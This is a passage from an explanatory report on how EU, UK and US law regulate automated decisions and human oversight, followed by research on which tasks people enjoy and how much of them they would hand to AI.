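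SCHUFA had described its work as analysis, one of the four stages of automation, but a score that nearly always determines the outcome is hard to separate from a decision. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers who interview only those at the top. The court set no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear how often a lender must depart from the score before its own employee counts as making the decision.

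In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU also limited the use of trade secrecy. People are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that considers this a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

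### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The part amending the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part amending the GDPR is still a proposal.

According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the Commission's text would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected and wanted to keep the prohibition in principle. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, offered a compromise that would keep the prohibition but make the contract exception easier to use (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

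The difficulty with that exception is the word "necessary". A bank could nearly always employ someone to assess loan applications, so on a strict reading it would almost never need to automate the task. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let a company automate a decision even if a person could also take it, though the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The draft leaves open what "necessary" would still rule out. If automation counts as necessary whenever it makes a contract cheaper or faster to conclude, the exception could cover most consumer services.

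The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

### The UK's move from approval to appeal

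The UK has already gone further. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes its new rules as "more permissive and safeguard-led". Organisations may now take most significant decisions without human involvement if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition largely survives for decisions that use sensitive data.

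A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Any assessment of this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A bank employee who mostly passes on a credit score would therefore be unlikely to count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the rules on entirely automated processing if someone had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, even if that person never used it.

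For a loan, the British and EU rules may lead to much the same procedure, because an EU bank can often rely on the contract exception. The rules differ more where there is no contract, because an EU organisation then needs explicit consent or a specific law, while a British one needs only the safeguards and an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

Under the British approach, a person reviews contested decisions after they are made, instead of reviewing every case beforehand. This saves a lot of reviewers' time. Contested cases probably contain more errors than average, and the affected person can supply facts that the system never had. But if an AI wrongly refuses 100 people and only ten appeal, even a perfect reviewer leaves 90 errors uncorrected. People who are ill, busy or unsure of the language may be the least likely to appeal and the most harmed by a refusal.

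### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

While Article 22 concerns individual decisions, Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of the system. Developers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
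- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for instance with a stop button.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

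Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this two-person check disproportionate in policing, migration or border control.

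Article 14 deals well with an overseer's power to stop an error and reasonably well with the knowledge needed to recognise one, but it sets no minimum time per case. An employer could train an overseer and provide a stop button, but allow only 15 seconds for each job application. A regulator might decide that such oversight wasn't effective, but until then the overseer would have to work that way.

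The provision on automation bias also looks weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that developers have to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but much of it comes from the workplace, which developers don't control. They suggest that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both developers and users should be responsible for the result. The experiment with AI-trained doctors supports their concern, since awareness alone didn't protect the doctors from the bias.

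### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk mainly because people use it in a listed area, such as employment, education, credit, essential public benefits, or border control. If the Act had no exceptions, the high-risk category would include a program that only renames files in a recruitment office.

Article 6 therefore exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Other systems can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type or detecting duplicate applications. They can also qualify by improving work a person has already finished, checking past human decisions for unusual patterns, or doing preparatory work for an assessment.

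This exemption is the closest EU law comes to the rule that dull, low-harm tasks can run without a person. It depends on how much the system influences the outcome, which is a more useful test than whether the task is dull. But a small procedural step can settle a case. If a housing office's software wrongly marks a family's application as a duplicate and removes it from the queue, the family loses its chance of a home before any official has made a decision. The developer first judges whether the exemption applies and has to document that judgment, so a regulator may discover a mistake only after the system is in use.

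### Oversight duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Omnibus postponed them. Cooley identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. According to the leasing industry association Leaseurope, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives lifts and toys as examples of such products.

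The delay was partly meant to give companies standards and guidelines before they must comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is sensible for a duty as vague as "effective" oversight, but it leaves job applicants in the EU with only Article 22 and older laws to protect them for another year, without Article 14. Most systems already in use by the new dates will be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply eventually.

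### Why an insurer's software may approve but not deny

American health insurers often check whether a patient medically needs a scan or an operation before paying for it. Under SB 1120, software may help with this check, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional has to decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

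Other states have passed similar laws. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually, using independent judgment. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials even in part, and Maryland doesn't allow an AI tool to deny, delay or modify care.

In practice, these laws let insurers automate most approvals. One sentence in SB 1120 reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which on a strict reading could include approvals, but the explicit ban on software covers only decisions against the patient.

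Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals harm different people. If the software wrongly approves a $2,000 scan, the insurer loses the money and spreads the cost over its customers. If it wrongly refuses the scan, a patient may learn about a tumour six months too late. Even without a law, the insurer has a financial reason to prevent wrongful approvals, but a wrongful refusal can save it money.

Appeals don't correct this imbalance well. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of denied requests for advance approval in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the other denials were likely wrong far less often. But if even a tenth of them were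 wrong, wrongful denials that nobody appealed would be almost as common as successful appeals. This is a good argument for checking denials in advance rather than relying on the British model of review on request.

Automated approvals can lead to injuries from unnecessary surgery, but the treating doctor has at least already judged the treatment worthwhile. Automating a denial lets software override that doctor's judgment.

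Whether the clinician's decision protects patients depends on how they make it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was a routine check of claims for common tests. Nobody could consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so deciding medical necessity this way would breach SB 1120. A regulator has to look at the insurer's records to detect such a breach, because the denial letter carries a doctor's name whether or not the doctor considered the patient's history.

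Under these laws, an insurer can still automate a refusal for a reason unrelated to medical need, such as a missing form. State insurance law also mostly doesn't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because a 1974 federal law overrides it.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green made the best-known criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they restrict solely automated decisions, require that officials be able to overrule an algorithm, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of these rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't.

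His other objection is that a promise of human oversight lends legitimacy to flawed or controversial algorithms. Governments can adopt them more easily because a person will supposedly catch any mistakes. When harm follows, that official becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that belongs to the agency and the software company. On this view, an oversight mandate that fails is worse than none, because without one the agency might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

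Poland's experience fits this criticism. From 2014, job centres used a computer profile to decide what help an unemployed person could get. Staff could change the profile, but according to the digital rights group Panoptykon they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This could mean that the profiles were right, but staff under time pressure had little reason to check.

Newer evidence supports this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one built to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. The experiment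 didn't test a legal mandate directly, but its overseers were the kind of people such a mandate relies on. Article 14 can't yet provide field evidence, and the insurance laws are too recent for a convincing comparison of denials before and after they took effect.

Green's claim about human ability is too strong for some settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, while the Polish staff often had no time to gather such information.

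Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a different reply in *Humans in the Loop*. A person may be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or take responsibility, so a person who fails to catch errors may still be useful. They want legislators to state which of these jobs the person has and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. This answers part of Green's criticism, but an agency whose officials catch few errors can misuse it by claiming that they were there for dignity all along.

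Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or bodies accountable to it, would then review the justification and could reject it. Before citing its officials as a safeguard, a housing office would need to show that they catch wrongful refusals under their real workload, for instance by planting errors in test cases.

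Review delays adoption, and if the software would make fewer wrongful refusals than the officials do, each month of delay causes harm. A public body can also approve a bad system, particularly one that saves money. Green wrote about governments, so extending his proposal to a private insurer would require a regulator with access to the insurer's data and the power to refuse permission.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep human overseers but design the rules on the assumption that some of them are incompetent or badly motivated. His safeguards include collective decisions, limited terms of office and outside scrutiny of the overseers. These would suit the approval of a whole system better than the review of 400 refunds a day. For routine cases, a legislator could adopt Green's evidence requirement and make insurers publish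 how many planted errors their clinicians catch and how long they spend on each denial.

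## How enjoyment of a task affects the choice

Legislators left enjoyment out of these laws because they wanted to protect the people a decision affects. But enjoyment is also a common reason for keeping a task, and unlike high stakes, it doesn't become a weaker reason as AI improves. There is less need for a pharmacist to check an AI's decisions as it makes fewer errors, and no need if it never errs.

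When people enjoy a task, part of its value lies in doing it, and a better result doesn't replace that part. If a machine made perfect ravioli every time, someone who spends a Sunday afternoon making ravioli could have an excellent dinner but would lose the afternoon's cooking. Their reason for making it themselves is separate from the risk of machine errors.

### When an enjoyable task is worth keeping

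A person who does a task for themselves is better off keeping it when:

B_h + e − k > B_a − s

B_h is the value of the result if the person does the task, and B_a is its value if the AI does it. e is the person's enjoyment of the task, k is the time and effort the task takes, and s is the time and effort needed to tell the AI what to do and check the result.

Suppose someone can cook dinner or leave it to a machine that would make an equally good meal. In this invented example, the person values the enjoyment of cooking at 10 points. Using the machine loses 2 points for setting it up and checking it. Cooking loses 15 points for time and effort after a long day at work, but only 4 at the weekend.

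| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of cooking (e) | 10 | 10 |
| Time and effort (k) | 15 | 4 |
| **Cooking, leaving out the value of the meal (e − k)** | **−5** | **+6** |
| **Using the machine, leaving out the value of the meal (−s)** | **−2** | **−2** |
| Better choice | Use the machine | Cook |

The person likes cooking equally on both days but automates it on one and does it themselves on the other. A product team that only asks people whether they enjoy cooking would miss this difference. Google PAIR's rice cooker example follows the same pattern.

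When the meals are equally good, the person cooks if time and effort, the sum of e and s, total less than 12 points. On a weekend, they use the machine only if its meal is worth at least 8 points more than their own. On a weekday, they would use it even if its meal were up to 3 points worse.

Better technology raises B_a and lowers s. Even if the machine needed no instructions or checking, the person would still cook at the weekend as long as the two meals were about equally good. But a large enough difference in the results can outweigh the enjoyment.

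The model treats enjoyment and effort as separate, but they often aren't. Cooking in a hurry is less fun, so e probably falls on a weekday, which strengthens the case for using the machine. Some effort is also part of the pleasure, as it is for people who climb a mountain for the challenge and wouldn't want to take a cable car instead.

The model also covers only one evening. Someone who uses the machine every weekday gets less practice, and may find weekend cooking harder and less enjoyable a year later.

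### Where the enjoyment comes from

How much of e remains when an AI takes over part of a task depends on what the person enjoys about it. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, traces intrinsic motivation to three needs: to feel that one is acting by one's own choice (autonomy), is good at something (competence) and is connected with other people (relatedness).

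AI can support or undermine these needs. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* says that AI is more likely to support people's motivation when it adds to their autonomy and competence. When a company builds it into a rigid workflow, employees may just follow its instructions. A cook who asks an AI how to rescue a sauce still controls the meal and may learn something. A cook in a restaurant chain who stirs when a screen says so does more of the physical work, but has lost both the choice and the skill.

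People may also enjoy a task because it is part of who they are, or because they take pride in doing it well. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed a programmer who had enjoyed mastering keyboard shortcuts and finding his way quickly around a large program, which he called the "mechanical parts" of coding. A designer trying to automate tedious work might well start with these parts, even though the programmer enjoyed them.

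Outsiders can easily misjudge which tasks people enjoy. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a survey which found that developers got more satisfaction from finding and fixing bugs than from their work in general. They wanted to stay involved even when software could make the repairs.

Learning is a benefit of doing a task, even an unpleasant one. A student who has an AI write an essay gets the essay but misses the practice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that offers to turn the bullet points in someone's therapy journal into a full entry. The entry might read better, but the point of the journal is for its owner to do the thinking. In the model, benefits like these can count as part of e because they come from doing the task. Unlike pleasure, some of them could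 shrink as machines improve, since a skill is worth less if nobody needs it.

A task's social meaning is separate from the enjoyment of doing it. A letter of condolence comforts someone partly because the writer took the trouble to write it, even if they didn't enjoy doing so. The recipient gets this benefit, so it belongs in B_h, the value of the result. An AI that cuts the writing time from an hour to a minute also removes much of what the recipient valued, even if every word is the same. If the recipient never finds out that an AI was used, the letter may comfort them just as much, but the comfort depends on a deception.

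Google PAIR cites telling loved ones how you feel about them as an example of a task with high emotional stakes. A message that an AI composed and sent would be a poor substitute, even if it were perfectly worded.

### Wanting credit for the result

In *Man Versus Machine*, Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018) tested whether people resist automation of activities they identify with. One of their six studies looked at purchases by 150 Americans who had chosen a new car for themselves and could drive a manual. Some months earlier, they had rated how far they saw driving as a hobby and as part of who they were. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, the odds of owning a manual car were about a third higher. Differences in driving skill and beliefs about which gearbox performed better didn't explain the link.

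Three experiments offered people an automated product, at least on paper.

| Choice | When identity was prominent | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch students could add a free battery that assists pedalling, after writing about cycling culture or about flowers | 66% took it | 78% took it |
| People chose between fishing rods, after reading that fishing was an important part of who they were or without reading this | 45% chose the automatic rod | 61% chose it |
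| People imagined being keen cyclists and buying a bicycle for weekend rides or for commuting | 57% took the free battery | 80% took it |

The last experiment resembles the cooking example. An imagined cyclist has little reason to refuse an electric bike for getting to work, but may want to do the pedalling on a weekend ride.

People who identify with an activity still accept automation of some parts of it. In another experiment, participants rated how willing they were to borrow a machine from a friend, from −3 to +3. For a machine that bakes the whole loaf, the average rating was 0.12 among those who imagined being keen bakers and 1.52 among other participants. For a machine that only kneads the dough, the averages were 1.08 and 1.25, which did not clearly differ. Participants had judged that kneading takes less skill than baking.

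How a product is described can change how people feel about it. Business students who identified strongly with cooking disliked a cooking machine when the advertisement said it completed the whole process at the touch of a button. When the advertisement stressed the user's control over the recipe, time and temperature, identifying with cooking made no clear difference to how students felt about the machine.

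Leung and colleagues attribute these results to people's wish to credit good outcomes to their own skill. In the fishing experiment, they measured that wish alongside expected enjoyment, skill and the number of fish each rod would catch. Only the wish for credit was a statistically significant explanation. The estimated effect of enjoyment was about as large but just missed significance, so the experiment doesn't show that enjoyment was unimportant.

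Participants generally expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, but many of those who identified with fishing turned it down, as the model predicts when part of the value lies in doing the task. Wanting credit also explains why a person can lose most of e while still doing some of the work. Somebody who measures flour into a bread machine and presses "start" has helped make the bread, but can't take much pride in it.

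Most of these studies asked people to imagine a situation, so participants who had just read that they were proud bakers may have answered as they thought a proud baker would. The car study avoids this problem, but it can't prove that identifying with driving caused the purchase.

### When the AI does only part of the work

Preventing errors and preserving enjoyment call for different kinds of human involvement. A person can prevent a harmful error by withholding approval at any point before the decision is final, but the enjoyment is often lost earlier, when the AI starts producing the work. A composer who approves every bar of an AI's symphony has full control over the music but hasn't composed it. Requiring human approval can therefore satisfy a hospital's safety rules and still take away the part of the job that its staff liked.

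Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested how the division of a creative task affects the people doing it. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. For the second story, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of three arrangements:

- **Confirmation:** ChatGPT came up with the idea, then outlined, drafted and edited the story. The students approved or rejected its work and were not allowed to add ideas.
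- **Human creativity:** the students came up with the idea and the outline without AI, and ChatGPT drafted and edited.
- **Copilot:** the students and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

Students who only confirmed were less satisfied than the others and expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The group rated its flexibility at 5.10 out of 7 on the first day and 4.31 on the second. Its stories also scored 0.43 points lower for quality than the copilot group's on a seven-point scale, after accounting for the first day's stories. All three groups took about the same time, so in this experiment students could keep the creative steps without losing the time savings.

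The confirmation arrangement was stricter than most real work, where people can usually suggest a change. Once the researchers adjusted for the first day's ratings, flexibility had not clearly fallen more in this group than in the others. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and those in the confirmation group complained that its writing was generic and flat. They may have been unhappy with the stories as well as with their small part in them. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to outlast such weaknesses because people want to exercise judgment and feel that the work is theirs. That is plausible, but an experiment with a current model would test it better.

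Using AI on one task may also make the next one less enjoyable. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, published in Scientific Reports. About 3,500 participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without help. The researchers concluded that AI can improve performance immediately, but that when people went back to working alone, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

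The model leaves out this loss because it treats each task separately. Suppose that using AI for an email saves someone 5 points but lowers their enjoyment of each of the next three tasks by 2 points. They lose 1 point overall, even though using AI seemed right for the email. The experiments covered only a short sequence of tasks, so they can't show how long the loss of motivation lasts or whether people get used to switching.

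The researchers attribute the loss to people feeling less connected to the work when they don't feel fully in charge of it. They suggest letting the AI outline a performance review and having the manager write it, so that the manager does more of the thinking. They also recommend rotating between AI-assisted and independent tasks. That advice is harder to follow, because motivation fell in the experiments when people went from an AI-assisted task to an independent one. Leaving the enjoyable tasks entirely to people for a whole day might work better than alternating every hour, although the experiments didn't test this.

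### From making to reviewing

Software developers have handed more of their work to AI than most professions have, so they offer an early view of how work changes when people move from making things to directing and reviewing a machine. Mali and colleagues asked 48 programmers, most of them professional software engineers, to rate 26 statements about their work with and without AI on a scale from 1 (low agreement) to 5 (high agreement). The average rating for entering a state of deep focus was 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it, and the average for having control over the design of the code was 4.54 without AI and 3.38 with it. Programmers also reported talking through problems with colleagues less often when they used AI, which suggests that they lost some connection with colleagues as well as some autonomy.

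Participants with at least five years' experience reported an overall change for the worse of 0.64 points, compared with 0.10 for the others. Many of the less experienced had hardly programmed without AI, so they had less to miss and less basis for comparison. The survey relied partly on memory, and some of the older programmers may remember the old way of working too fondly. Participants also reported little change in writing code from scratch or fixing bugs, so AI hadn't taken those activities away from most of them.

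Nine other programmers, who had never used AI for programming, rated how much they expected to enjoy it. On average, they predicted a 1.27-point drop in enjoyment, while those who had used it reported a drop of 0.48. People may overestimate how much enjoyment they would lose, or those who would lose the most may be the ones who avoid AI.

Interviews by Alami and colleagues show that AI's effect on enjoyment depends heavily on which part of the work it takes over. They spoke to 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. All ten software engineers described some loss of meaning or satisfaction, as did one of the three testers and one of the three architects, but none of the five senior managers did. One engineer, who had thought of himself as someone who writes code, now described himself as "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code".

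A tester at the same company said she really liked working with AI, which helped her find gaps in her tests. Her job had always been to look for faults, and AI helped her do that rather than giving her a different task. An architect, whose job is to plan how a system fits together, was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes. But he also complained that AI was taking away all the fun parts and called himself a "prompt monkey". A single rating of how much he enjoyed AI would have hidden both reactions.

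The company was pressing its staff to use AI and measured their progress, which could lower enjoyment by itself. The researchers had also set out to study psychological costs, so the interviews were more likely to bring up losses than gains. But there is similar evidence from other work. In *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), one developer compares directing AI agents to being an air-traffic controller, with constant interruptions instead of deep immersion in a problem. Another says that more gets done but something real has gone. In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half the participants disagreed that AI makes work more fulfilling, even though developers valued it for repetitive and time-consuming tasks.

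Some studies find that AI makes work more rewarding. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because people find their work more meaningful and feel more capable of creative work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more satisfying when they interacted directly with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. In education, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which generative AI raised students' motivation.

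These findings are compatible with the engineers' complaints. An AI tutor that gives feedback can raise both competence and enjoyment, because the student still solves the problem and gets help improving. When an AI writes the program, the engineer is left to check it. Some people like checking, as the tester did, but an employer can't assume that someone who loved making things will enjoy checking them.

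Developers have found ways to keep doing the parts of their work they value. The engineer who used to think of himself as someone who writes code starts each day by coding by hand for a while. He does this mainly to keep his skills, which he also needs for reviewing the AI's work, but a company could set aside time for enjoyable work in the same way.

### Whether AI is reaching the enjoyable tasks

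People usually hope that AI will take the dull work and leave them the interesting parts. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up fit this hope. They asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well, including whether a task made them happy, required new ideas or left them free to decide how to do it. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks across 512 occupations.

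One study measured exposure to AI with an index that matches tasks to patents. It compared 3,179 high-exposure tasks with 2,349 low-exposure tasks, all done mainly on a computer. The highly exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks scored higher for awareness of other people's emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and feeling socially connected. Drafting the first layout for a page, as an art director does, is an example of an exposed task, while counselling a student depends more on personal contact.

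If this pattern holds, a company that automates whatever AI can do may take away much of the work its employees enjoy. It may also leave them with more contact with other people, which some would enjoy and others would find exhausting.

A task can count as exposed even if nobody has automated it, because many patented inventions never reach a workplace. The measure also doesn't distinguish between an AI that draws the layout and one that finds the right photograph for the art director, although the first could remove the pleasure of the task and the second could add to it.

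The simulated ratings are a second weakness. Adding GPT-4o's ratings to the workers' own raised a standard measure of agreement between raters by 0.108. But adding the same ratings shuffled at random among the tasks raised it by 0.079, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement had nothing to do with judging particular tasks correctly. The shuffled ratings performed significantly worse, which shows that GPT-4o captured something about how workers see their tasks. On average, it disagreed with workers only slightly more than they disagreed with each other.

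As a more direct test, the researchers left out the simulated ratings and found the same pattern for six of the seven qualities, including happiness and freedom, but not for creativity. The finding that AI is reaching the most creative tasks therefore depends on GPT-4o's ratings of creativity, while workers' own ratings support the results for happiness and freedom. The differences may be small, since the researchers counted any statistically reliable gap of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

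Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers how an AI system should behave when it helps with the same tasks. The developers preferred polite systems, while workers preferred straightforward ones, so developers can evidently misjudge what would make someone else's work more pleasant. The researchers suggest letting people mark any stage of a task they want to do themselves, so that the AI offers only suggestions or feedback at that stage. This would work for a designer who chooses how to work, but it would do little to protect one whose manager sets the deadline assuming that the AI does everything.

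### Whose enjoyment counts

A hobbyist can usually apply the model without consulting anyone, because the same person enjoys the task, spends the time and gets the result. Other people may still have an interest, such as a family that might prefer automated cooking if cooking by hand delays dinner until nine.

When a task at work is automated, the employee loses any enjoyment of it, while the employer gets most of the savings. Suppose a designer's enjoyment of sketching is worth $20 a day to her, and having an AI make equally good sketches would save the studio $15 a day. Their combined benefit is $5 a day greater if she keeps sketching, but the studio gains $15 a day by automating. She could offer to take $16 a day less in pay to keep the task, which would leave both better off than automating it. Few employees can bargain over single tasks, and she might reasonably resent paying for something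 that used to come with the job.

If the AI saved $30 a day instead, automation would be better overall. The studio could pay her $20 for the lost enjoyment and still gain $10, but it has no obligation to do so. Employers have some reason to care about enjoyment, because people leave dull jobs and may demand higher pay to stay. Intrinsic motivation also helps people notice rare errors, as the visual search experiments found. But a profit-seeking employer will value enjoyment only as far as it affects costs or results, and that may be much less than the employee values it.

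Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate before workers can take part, and recommend giving workers a say, for example through formal consultation or collective bargaining. Workers know which parts of their job they value, and without their input managers might remove an enjoyable task to save very little. But workers may exaggerate their enjoyment to protect their jobs, so a short trial in which they compare both ways of working would be more informative than a survey alone.

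The conflict is sharper when the result affects a patient or client. In the invented medication example, a doctor working without AI caused an average of $500 of harm per decision, and the AI with a pharmacist's review caused about $210. A doctor who kept the task because they enjoyed it would expose each patient to about $290 of extra expected harm that the patient hadn't agreed to.

If everyone's gains and losses are simply added up, with the doctor's happiness counting as much as anyone else's, the doctor's enjoyment would have to be worth more than $350 per decision to justify keeping the task in human hands, after including the cost of the doctor's and the pharmacist's time. There is also a reason to leave the enjoyment out of the sum. Patients trust doctors to make these decisions in the patients' interest, and a doctor who trades some of a patient's safety for more interesting work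 breaks that trust.

A professional's enjoyment can still decide between two methods that serve the client equally well. It can also improve the result, if a lawyer who likes drafting contracts pays closer attention to them. But these claims need evidence, because people who love a task have a reason to believe that they do it best. In the car and fishing studies, people who identified with the activity didn't think the automated product performed any worse, but they preferred to do without it. A hobbyist can admit that freely, while a radiologist who prefers to read scans without AI may find it easier to say that the AI isn't safe. A hospital should therefore compare error rates before accepting that argument.

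Clients may also care who does the work. Someone who commissions a portrait may want a painter to have spent weeks looking at them, even if an AI could produce a better likeness in seconds. A patient might accept a slightly less accurate diagnosis from a doctor who has known them for years. That choice is reasonable if the patient understands the difference in accuracy, but the doctor can't make it for them.

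## What people say they would hand over, and what they do hand over

Most tasks are to some degree enjoyable, tiring and risky. An experiment on one feature, such as how far people identify with fishing, can't show how much that feature matters to them compared with the others. Several research teams have therefore asked people to rate many features of a task and to say how much of it they would leave to an AI. Records from working AI agents show how much people actually leave to them, which doesn't always match what people say.

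### A hundred tasks, from bedtime stories to jury duty

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, ran the first study of this kind. They collected about 1,000 responses from American online workers on 100 tasks, including cleaning the house, serving on a jury and breaking up with a partner. Each respondent rated the difficulty and risk of one task and their trust in AI to do it. They then chose whether the task should be done without AI, led by a person with AI's help, led by AI with a person's help, or fully automated. Half imagined doing the task themselves and also rated their motivation, while the other half imagined asking someone else to do it.

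People seldom chose full automation, and it wasn't the average preference for any of the 100 tasks. They most often wanted a person to lead and the AI to help.

Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability, at 0.52 in one half of the survey and 0.59 in the other. People were less willing to delegate tasks that they thought required social skills or creativity, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.30.

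No measure of risk or motivation had a statistically significant correlation with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 tests. The correction sets a stricter standard for each result because about one test in 20 would otherwise look significant by chance. With roughly 500 responses in each half, a correlation had to be at least about 0.14 in size to be significant. The three measures of risk fell just short among people who imagined asking someone else, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.135. Risk clearly mattered less than trust in this survey, but it may still have had a weak effect.

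Motivation also seemed to matter for some tasks. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8, and scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3. People considered the meeting riskier and trusted the AI about equally with both tasks. But they were much more motivated to read the stories for the sake of it, rating that motivation 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for scheduling the meeting. Only about five people rated each task, though, and the researchers picked this pair to illustrate the point.

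The averages are unreliable because there were so few ratings. People who rated the same task also disagreed a great deal, and agreement was barely better than chance among those who imagined doing the task themselves. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most disputed tasks.

### What workers want and what experts think possible

In early 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers a similar question for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations, and workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

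For 46.1 per cent of tasks, the average was above 3, which the researchers count as a positive attitude. Only 7 per cent averaged 4 or more, and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less.

Workers who gave a rating of 3 or higher could select several reasons. They wanted to free up time for more valuable work in 69 per cent of cases, called the task repetitive in 47 per cent, expected better quality in 47 per cent, and found the task stressful in 26 per cent. This fits the first half of the usual rule, that dull work should go to machines.

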